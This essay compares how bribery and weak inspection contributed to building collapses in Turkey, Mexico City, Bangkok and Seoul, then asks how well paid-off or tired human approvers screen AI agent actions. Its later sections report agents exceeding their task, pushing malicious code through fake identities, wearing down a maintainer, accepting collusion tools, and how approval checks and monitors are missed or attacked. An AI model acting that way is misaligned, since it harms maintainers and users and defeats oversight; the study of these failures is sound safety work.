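Cases against private builders can reach a firmer result than cases against officials. BirGün's *İstinaf, deprem davasında AKP'li müteahhite verilen cezayı hukuka uygun buldu* reports that the appeal court upheld a sentence of 13 years and nine months for the contractor of a block where 67 people died. A contractor's responsibility for weak concrete is easier to show than an official's responsibility for failing to notice it, so the difference needn't mean that officials were less to blame. The permission rule and the separate files also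 delay the officials' cases, and evidence gets harder to find with each year.

The reported charges against officials in these cases are for negligence or misuse of office, so even a final conviction would not prove the first two links.

### Old buildings, soft ground and extreme shaking

Defence lawyers and some official experts have blamed the collapses on the earthquakes themselves, and recordings of the shaking partly support this. At stations in Antakya and Pazarcık, the shaking exceeded the level in Turkey's 2018 building code, which engineers expect about once in 475 years, across most of the vibration frequencies that matter to buildings. For rapid vibrations, which affect low and stiff buildings most, it also exceeded the level expected once in 2,475 years. Seismologists had not anticipated that so many segments of the fault would break together.

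A building can withstand stronger shaking than it was designed for, because the code is meant to leave a margin of safety. Weak concrete or missing steel uses up that margin. Extreme shaking and bad construction therefore often cause a collapse together, and a court doesn't have to choose between them to conclude that the victims would have survived in a sound building. But where the shaking was strongest, it is harder to show that an honest inspection would have saved them.

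Furkan Apartmanı was the only building to fall in Nizip, so the strength of the earthquake can't fully explain its collapse. Investigators looked into an allegation that someone had cut columns in the building, and the court convicted three owners of the business premises on its lower level. But if someone cut the columns after officials signed the occupancy permit, an honest check might have found nothing.

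The age of the buildings is a simpler explanation than bribery for most of the deaths in Hatay. Most of the wrecked buildings went up before 1999, under older rules and before private inspection existed. Some owners surely bribed municipal officials in those years, but a building that met a weak old code could fall even if nobody had falsely approved it. In 2011, a study of Antakya put the number of buildings at risk at 12,000 to 13,000, and in 2021 officials acknowledged flaws in construction in their risk reports for Hatay and Gaziantep. Neither bribes nor old codes explain why the authorities failed to strengthen those buildings after the warnings.

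### Colegio Rébsamen, Mexico City

On 19 September 2017 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake brought down part of the Colegio Enrique Rébsamen, a private school in the south of Mexico City. The collapse killed 19 children and seven adults. The owner and head teacher, Mónica García Villegas, had built an apartment for herself on top of one of the school buildings. The extra floor added weight that the structure could not safely carry in an earthquake.

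Mexico City relies on private engineers and architects, known as *directores responsables de obra* (responsible directors of works), to certify that buildings meet the code. The city licenses them, but the building's owner hires and pays them. Juan Mario Velarde Gámez had certified the school as safe. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 208 years in prison for the 26 deaths, although Mexican law limits how long a prisoner can serve. In 2020 another court sentenced García Villegas to 31 years.

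These convictions establish the last two links more firmly than the Turkish cases do. The certificate was false, and a competent engineer who examined the added floor would have had reason not to certify it. The first two links remain unknown. Velarde received a fee, as every engineer in his position does, and the verdicts did not depend on a bribe. An engineer who wants more work from the owner can be lenient for an ordinary fee, as Gujarat's auditors were.

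The borough of Tlalpan had a second chance to stop the school from using the building. Years before the earthquake, it found unauthorised construction there and ordered the work to stop, but the apartment was still in place in 2017. Bribery, slow legal procedure or a shortage of inspectors could each explain why nobody enforced the order. Unlike the engineer, the borough's staff had identified the problem, so better inspection alone would not have protected the children.

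### The State Audit Office tower, Bangkok

On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down the unfinished headquarters tower of Thailand's State Audit Office, about 1,000 kilometres away. The office, which audits government spending, later put the toll at 93 dead and three missing. The tower was the only building in Thailand to collapse completely, according to The Straits Times' *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case*.

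The neighbouring buildings survived, as they did at Furkan Apartmanı, so extreme shaking alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Long, slow waves from distant earthquakes do affect tall buildings on Bangkok's soft ground, but the city has many other towers. This one was unfinished, which might have made it more vulnerable, but the official inquiry found specific faults in the lowest floors, which were already carrying the floors above.

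#### What the inquiry found

Engineers from a government department and several universities investigated the collapse, and the prime minister announced their results in June 2025. The Nation's *One year on, no accountability in 2.1bn-baht audit office collapse* (2026) lists four findings:

1. The collapse began on floors one to four, where the shear walls failed. These are the stiff walls around lifts and stairs that resist sideways forces.
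2. Concrete from the shear walls was weaker than the required standard.
3. The construction drawings did not comply with the law.
4. The steel reinforcement did not extend far enough into the joints to anchor them properly.

Early accounts disagreed about the concrete. The Thaiger's *PM confirms flawed construction behind state office collapse* reported both that the steel and concrete met standards and that the concrete was substandard. Both could be true if the concrete met the standard on delivery and builders then placed it badly. Later summaries, including the State Audit Office's own, list low concrete strength as a finding.

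The third finding is the most useful for judging the approvals, because a reviewer can check drawings before anyone pours concrete. A late design revision had altered the lift core and its walls. Khaosod English's *Luxury Redesign Under Scrutiny in Fatal Bangkok Building Collapse* (2025) reports that a senior engineer had to endorse any structural change, and that a supervising engineer from PKW, the joint venture hired to oversee construction, then had to validate it before it went to the contractors. If the drawings broke the law, either both checks failed or at least one never took place.

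#### Signatures that engineers disown

Thailand's Department of Special Investigation examined the supervision documents for the collapsed State Audit Office building, and 30 people named as construction supervisors said their signatures were forged. Only eight people confirmed theirs, according to Globe's *30 Forged Signatures Found in State Audit Building Documents*. One engineer, who is also a senator, told police that his name appeared on the amended lift-shaft design without his consent. He said he had nothing to do with the project but knew a PKW employee who had contacted him earlier, as Bangkok Post's *Senator's name 'illegally used' as collapsed State Audit Office project manager* reports.

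This evidence does not prove the headlines' claim that 30 signatures were forged. After a collapse that killed more than 90 people, anyone whose name is on the drawings has a strong reason to deny signing them. Thirty separate denials are harder to dismiss than one, but they need support from handwriting tests or work records. Prosecutors have charged some of the defendants with forging documents, and the court has not yet ruled.

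If the denials are true, those engineers never approved the tower, so nobody bought their approval. A forger can use an engineer's name to produce the same orderly file that a bribe would, without getting the engineer's agreement or paying the engineer.

#### Bid-rigging allegations and the trials

The corruption allegations mainly concern how PKW won its contract. Investigators say officials altered the tender terms to favour a company in the joint venture, according to The Phuket News. To qualify, PKW also allegedly listed staff who did not work for it. The Nation's *DSI submits corruption case files involving bid-rigging in SAO building construction* (2025) reports that the investigators sent files on 76 people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in June 2025. About 70 of them were state officials, including several senior executives of the audit office.

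By July 2026 the commission had made no finding against anyone. That month a well-known journalist claimed on Facebook that executives had rigged the tender for someone who demanded money. The Thaiger reported the claim but stressed that it was a personal opinion. It is the closest thing to an allegation of payment in the case, but it doesn't describe a bribe to approve a defective wall.

Even so, rigging the choice of supervisor could do more damage than buying a single approval. A contractor who bribes an honestly chosen engineer must do so each time a problem comes up, and the engineer may refuse. If corrupt officials appoint a supervising firm that lacks qualified staff, every later approval is unreliable without any further bribes. Investigators would then find no bribe for the lift-core drawings, even though corruption had helped get them approved.

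The main criminal trial covers 23 people and companies involved in the design, supervision and construction. Prosecutors filed the charges in August 2025, and all the defendants deny them. A verdict is unlikely soon. The court scheduled the first prosecution witness for July 2026, with 62 hearing dates for the prosecution and more than 180 witnesses for the defence, according to The Thaiger's *คดีตึก สตง. ถล่ม ไปถึงไหนแล้ว?*.

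In November 2026, a Bangkok court convicted a director of China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), one of the two main contractors. It sentenced him to three years for running a construction business through Thai shareholders who concealed its foreign ownership, and jailed three of the shareholders. The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case* notes that the verdict covered only the ownership charges. The concealment may have let an ineligible firm work on the tower, but the court made no finding about the strength of the walls or the honesty of the people who approved them.

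### A collapse where courts found bribery

The Sampoong department store in Seoul collapsed on 29 June 1995 and killed 502 people. Its owners had changed the original plans to turn the building into a department store and add a fifth floor. The columns were too slender for the load, and heavy cooling equipment on the roof added more weight. Korean courts convicted the company's chairman of criminal negligence. They also convicted district officials who had taken bribes to approve the illegal changes.

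Sampoong is the clearest of these cases at every step from bribe to collapse. There was no earthquake to blame. Officials had approved specific changes to the building in return for money, so prosecutors did not have to infer a bribe from lax enforcement.

The store in Seoul had also been open for only about five years, so investigators could still reach the officials, the owners and their financial records. When the Isias Hotel fell, its permits were 22 and 30 years old, and some of the officials who approved Turkey's older buildings are dead. The lack of a proven bribe in the Turkish cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody paid one. Bangkok's investigators have much fresher evidence, and if anyone paid a bribe over the tower, they have a far better chance of proving it.

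## Would a paid-off human approver of AI actions screen anything?

Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, need a person's approval before they act. Like a building inspector, that person could take a bribe to misuse this power. Nobody appears to have published a field study of people who took bribes to approve an agent's actions, so any answer is an inference from the studies of licences, tests and audits, and from experiments with unbribed approvers.

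### Where people approve what agents do

Programmers give many of these approvals. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company began giving this decision to an automated check for most of its subscribers, although users can switch back. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes another agent, which is instructed to get approval before it makes a purchase, sends an email, submits a form or types sensitive information, but not before an ordinary web search. Open-source maintainers decide whether to merge code that agents propose. People at companies also approve the release of new systems, but the experiments below did not test those decisions.

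The main argument for reserving some decisions for people is that nobody can undo certain mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have large effects. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) also recommends that people oversee high-impact actions, because the AI agents in its simulated governments often broke the rules. Even Anthropic, which now promotes its automated check, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These recommendations assume that the human reviewer will stop harmful actions that the software would let through.

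### What approvers screen when nobody pays them

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of the requests were bad, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They do refuse some things, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Testing whether they notice danger requires planting a request that they should refuse.

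Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved harmless commands, but the rate can be at most 100%. This sets an upper limit on their screening power, the ratio of the two approval rates. The last row of the table comes from a smaller experiment on everyday tasks.

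| Approvers | Harmful or unrequested actions approved | Harmless or required actions approved | Screening power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 86% | Not reported | At most 1.16 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | About 83% | Not reported | At most 1.2 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | About 95% | Not reported | At most 1.05 |
| People without a software background | 40% | 94% | 2.3 |

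Anthropic published its results to justify showing users fewer requests, so it had an interest in finding that humans performed poorly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and a developer whose own files were at stake might look more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert than usual.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the smaller experiment. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions; 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They took about eight seconds over each decision and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. The approval rate was lowest (21%) for a public post saying that the user was travelling and highest (88%)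 for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would be glad of that call, so approving it is hardly a failure of oversight. Excluding it lowers the approval rate for unrequested actions to 32% and raises the screening power to 2.9.

Fatigue probably isn't the main reason the participants in Yan's study did better than Anthropic's testers. The testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, whereas a command can be hard to interpret. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking them, and in 31 the request told them too little, with some reports in both groups.

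Interviews and surveys can miss this problem if they treat each approval as a considered choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Many users avoid the decision by switching off permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way.

### Two maintainers under pressure from agents

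The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents that went far beyond their task during one such test. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

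However, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student with no authority over the project recognised the malware and warned the maintainer. The student did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and briefly doubted his own judgement when two accounts contradicted him. His help makes the refusal weaker evidence of how a maintainer would act alone. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success, and that the margin was narrow.

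A few months earlier, a maintainer of the installer for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, had given in to an apparent AI agent. In May 2026 Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality team wrote on the project's mailing list that the agent had submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with machine-written justifications until it "overwhelmed" the maintainer, who merged one of the fixes. The owner of the account the agent used said that someone had compromised his credentials, but Williamson could not tell whether this was true. Another member of the installer team recalled that the agent's replies had seemed a bit odd but plausible. Williamson checked the account's bug-tracker activity for the year and found nothing outright malicious.

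These two cases can't show how often maintainers give way, and neither account mentions an offer of money. But the Fedora case suggests that persistence can sometimes win an approval without a bribe.

### The bribery of Coinbase's support staff

Criminals bribe technology staff when the access is valuable enough. In May 2025 Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid support workers abroad to copy customer data and had then demanded a $20 million ransom. SecurityWeek reported that the criminals offered cash to a small group of insiders. Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase confirms insider breach impacting nearly 70K users amid $20M extortion attempt* (2025) reports that the breach affected nearly 70,000 customers. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected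 the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

The support workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. The ransom demand equalled at least 4,000 years of that pay, so the criminals could have offered each worker far more than his salary and still expected a large profit.

Accounts differ on how soon Coinbase noticed the breach. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the company had detected unauthorised access by support staff in earlier months and dismissed the people involved. Cybersecurity Help writes that the breach happened on 26 December 2024 and went undetected until the ransom demand of 11 May. Both could be partly right if Coinbase had caught individual workers without realising that the same criminals were paying them. In December 2025 the company's chief executive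 announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

These workers sold data rather than approvals, so the case doesn't measure screening. It is still relevant to how companies choose approvers. If a low-paid contractor can approve an agent's payments or its access to customer records, criminals have the same reason to approach him.

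### Who would pay an approver, and for what

The bribe could come from an outsider who wants a project to accept his code or an employee who wants an agent to send money. It might also come from the agent itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform could pay people to take part in a crime, but it reports no experiment in which an agent did so.

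A bribe that guarantees approval is worth at most

chance of refusal without the bribe × value of having the action go ahead.

Suppose an action is worth $10,000 to whoever requests it, and a careful approver refuses 10% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones. Someone with a harmless request would pay up to $1,000 for approval, and someone with a harmful request up to $9,000. Payment is therefore a sign that the request is harmful. In the health service that Weaver studied, richer candidates tended to be more capable, but there is no obvious reason why richer people would ask AI agents to take safer actions.

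An approver as careless as Anthropic's testers would refuse the harmful request only 13.6% of the time, so the bribe is worth at most $1,360. Bribery is therefore mainly a threat where approvers screen well. A company that trains its reviewers to catch more would make them more worth bribing, so it would also need to watch them more closely.

People with harmless requests may also pay if the approver is slow or refuses at random. Delhi's examiners apparently pushed good drivers to use brokers in this way. A payment would then be weaker evidence that a request is dangerous, but still no evidence that it is safe.

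An approver might charge more for a harmful action, or refuse it, if he expected trouble. Delhi's brokers charged non-drivers hardly more than drivers, but the approver of an AI agent's action may be easier to trace than a driving examiner. If the log contains his name and the agent deletes a company's main database, his employer could question him the same day. He would also have reason to refuse an action that endangered him, such as one that exposed his personal data. He has much less to fear from a leak that nobody notices for a year. Out of self-interest, he would therefore still block some actions that cause sudden, obvious harm, but few whose harm is slow or hard to trace.

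A paid-off approver may still enforce rules that a superior can check afterwards, for the same reason. Suppose a company requires a second signature for payments above $5,000 and automated tests for new code. The records would show if either was missing, so a paid approver would probably insist on both. Whether the payment was fraudulent or the code harmful is a matter of judgement, and the only record of that judgement may be the word "approved". Bertrand and colleagues did not test this distinction directly in Delhi, and it is also untested for approvers of AI actions.

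A programmer who supervises his own agent chose the task and wants it finished, so he has a reason to approve its actions even if nobody bribes him, but he also suffers if the agent destroys his work. Someone who approves actions that affect customers or the public may have the same reason to approve but not share the risk. If any of several people can give an approval, people with harmful requests will prefer the approver known to sell it.

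### An illustration with 1,000 requests

Suppose, for illustration, that agents submit 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The careful approver in the table approves 90% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, like the driving test in the first example. The tired approver approves every harmless request and nine of the ten harmful ones, which is close to what Anthropic's testers did.

| Approver | Harmless requests approved (of 990) | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Screening power |
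|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and unpaid | 891 | 1 | 9 |
| Careful, but paid to pass all ten harmful requests | 891 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Careful, paid for all ten, but refuses the four most likely to expose him | 891 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Tired and unpaid | 990 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Tired, and paid to pass all ten harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1 |

Bribery gets nine more harmful actions past the careful approver but only one more past the tired one. If only three of the ten harmful requests came with a bribe, the careful approver would approve about four of the ten on average, and his screening power would be 2.4.

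A manager who watched only the approval rate would miss the change, because harmful requests are so rare that the bribes hardly affect the total. The careful approver passes 892 requests when he is honest and 901 when he has sold all ten approvals.

The screening power of 1.5 in the third row overstates how well the approver screens. He is protecting himself, so the six harmful actions he approves are the ones least likely to be traced back to him. These may also do damage for the longest, but screening power counts every harmful action equally.

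### Checking the log, adding approvers and changing who pays

AI actions are easier to recheck than driving tests, because a second reviewer can examine exactly what the first one approved, while a driver may have improved since the test. After AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the review covered more than 212,000 messages. It took hours and days, whereas the Illinois recalls took years.

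Even a partial review could deter a paid approver. Suppose a company re-tests a random 20% of approvals, the share used in Gujarat, and the second check catches 89% of harmful actions, the rate at which Anthropic's automated check blocked the planted commands. The company then has an 18% chance of discovering each harmful approval. If an approver sells ten of them, the company has an 86% chance of finding at least one. If it re-tests only 5% of approvals, that chance is 37%.

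The log has to contain enough for a reviewer to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a short, routine-looking command can run a whole script, so a record of the command alone may not show what the approver let through. A later review can lead to the approver's dismissal, but it cannot undo an irreversible action. Stopping that harm requires a second check before the agent acts.

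Finding a harmful approval would not prove bribery either. Given ten harmful requests, an honest reviewer as careless as Anthropic's testers would approve all ten about 23% of the time. Where ordinary review is this weak, a paid approver can plausibly blame tiredness. A careful reviewer would almost never approve all ten, so better review would also make bribery easier to recognise.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures fatigue well but may miss corruption. An approver who passes bad requests only for bribes has no reason to let a planted error through, because nobody paid him to. A company that wants to find bribery also has to re-examine real approvals.

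Companies can also require more than one approver. According to Mitchell, cybersecurity specialists warned after AISI's report against approval processes that depend on a single person's judgement. In the illustration, a careful, unbribed second approver would reduce the harmful approvals from ten to one, but a tired second approver would reduce them only to nine. A second signature can therefore add little protection. The Bangkok tower's illegal drawings suggest the same, since they should have gone through two separate checks. Having to bribe several people should at least make corruption more expensive.

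The second approver can be software. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so 110 (10.4%) would have got past both. With the automated check still in place, bribing every tester would have raised that only to 116 (11.0%), because the testers had caught so few of the commands the software missed. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's.

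Those commands were clearly dangerous, and nobody had designed them to deceive the check. Apollo Research, which tests AI safety, tried attacks designed to find the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work. The check also doesn't protect against a bribed approver who has the authority to turn it off, so somebody else should control the settings.

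An approver has nothing to sell if the rule is made in advance and he cannot change it. Yan let 35 participants set such rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for 16. Most participants wanted to keep the decision, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

Changing who pays the approver could also help. An employer could pay reviewers of AI actions from a budget that does not depend on how many actions go ahead, although the Gujarat experiment did not test this kind of neutral pay on its own. Neutral pay would remove the ordinary pressure to approve, but it would not stop an outsider from offering a bribe. Better wages might make a bribe less tempting, though the Coinbase criminals were seeking sums that no reasonable wage could match.

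### AI agents that face improper offers

AI agents can respond to improper offers even though an automated reviewer has no use for cash. In simulations by Vedanta and Kumaraguru, agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three forms of government. A separate AI model checked the transcripts for "core corruption", which covers abuse of authority as well as exchanges of favours or money. It found core corruption in 60% of runs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet agents under a federal system, and in none of their runs under a system with more collective oversight. The figures for GPT-5 mini were 42% and 30%. The exact rates are very uncertain, because the percentages imply only about ten runs for each pairing of model and system. The rates also don't count bribes separately.

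*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests something closer to bribe-taking. Agents playing competitive games could accept a secret tool for colluding with another player. Some accepted it while acknowledging it was unfair. Acceptance also depended on the wording of the offer, so an agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool if the description didn't mention unfairness.

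An experiment on auditing had the opposite result. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave AI agents the role of an accountant who estimates a figure in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid debts. Someone then told the agent, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. In some versions, that person was the agent's superior or the client's finance chief and hinted at a career benefit. The agents changed their estimates less when they received this hint, which they described as a threat to their independence.

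This is evidence that the agents recognised an improper offer, but not that they could resist temptation, because an AI agent has no career to advance. Without the career hint, the agents changed their estimates when a superior, colleague or outside reviewer disagreed, but in most cases not when the client did. An AI reviewer of this kind would not be fully independent of the people it works with, and those people can still take bribes.
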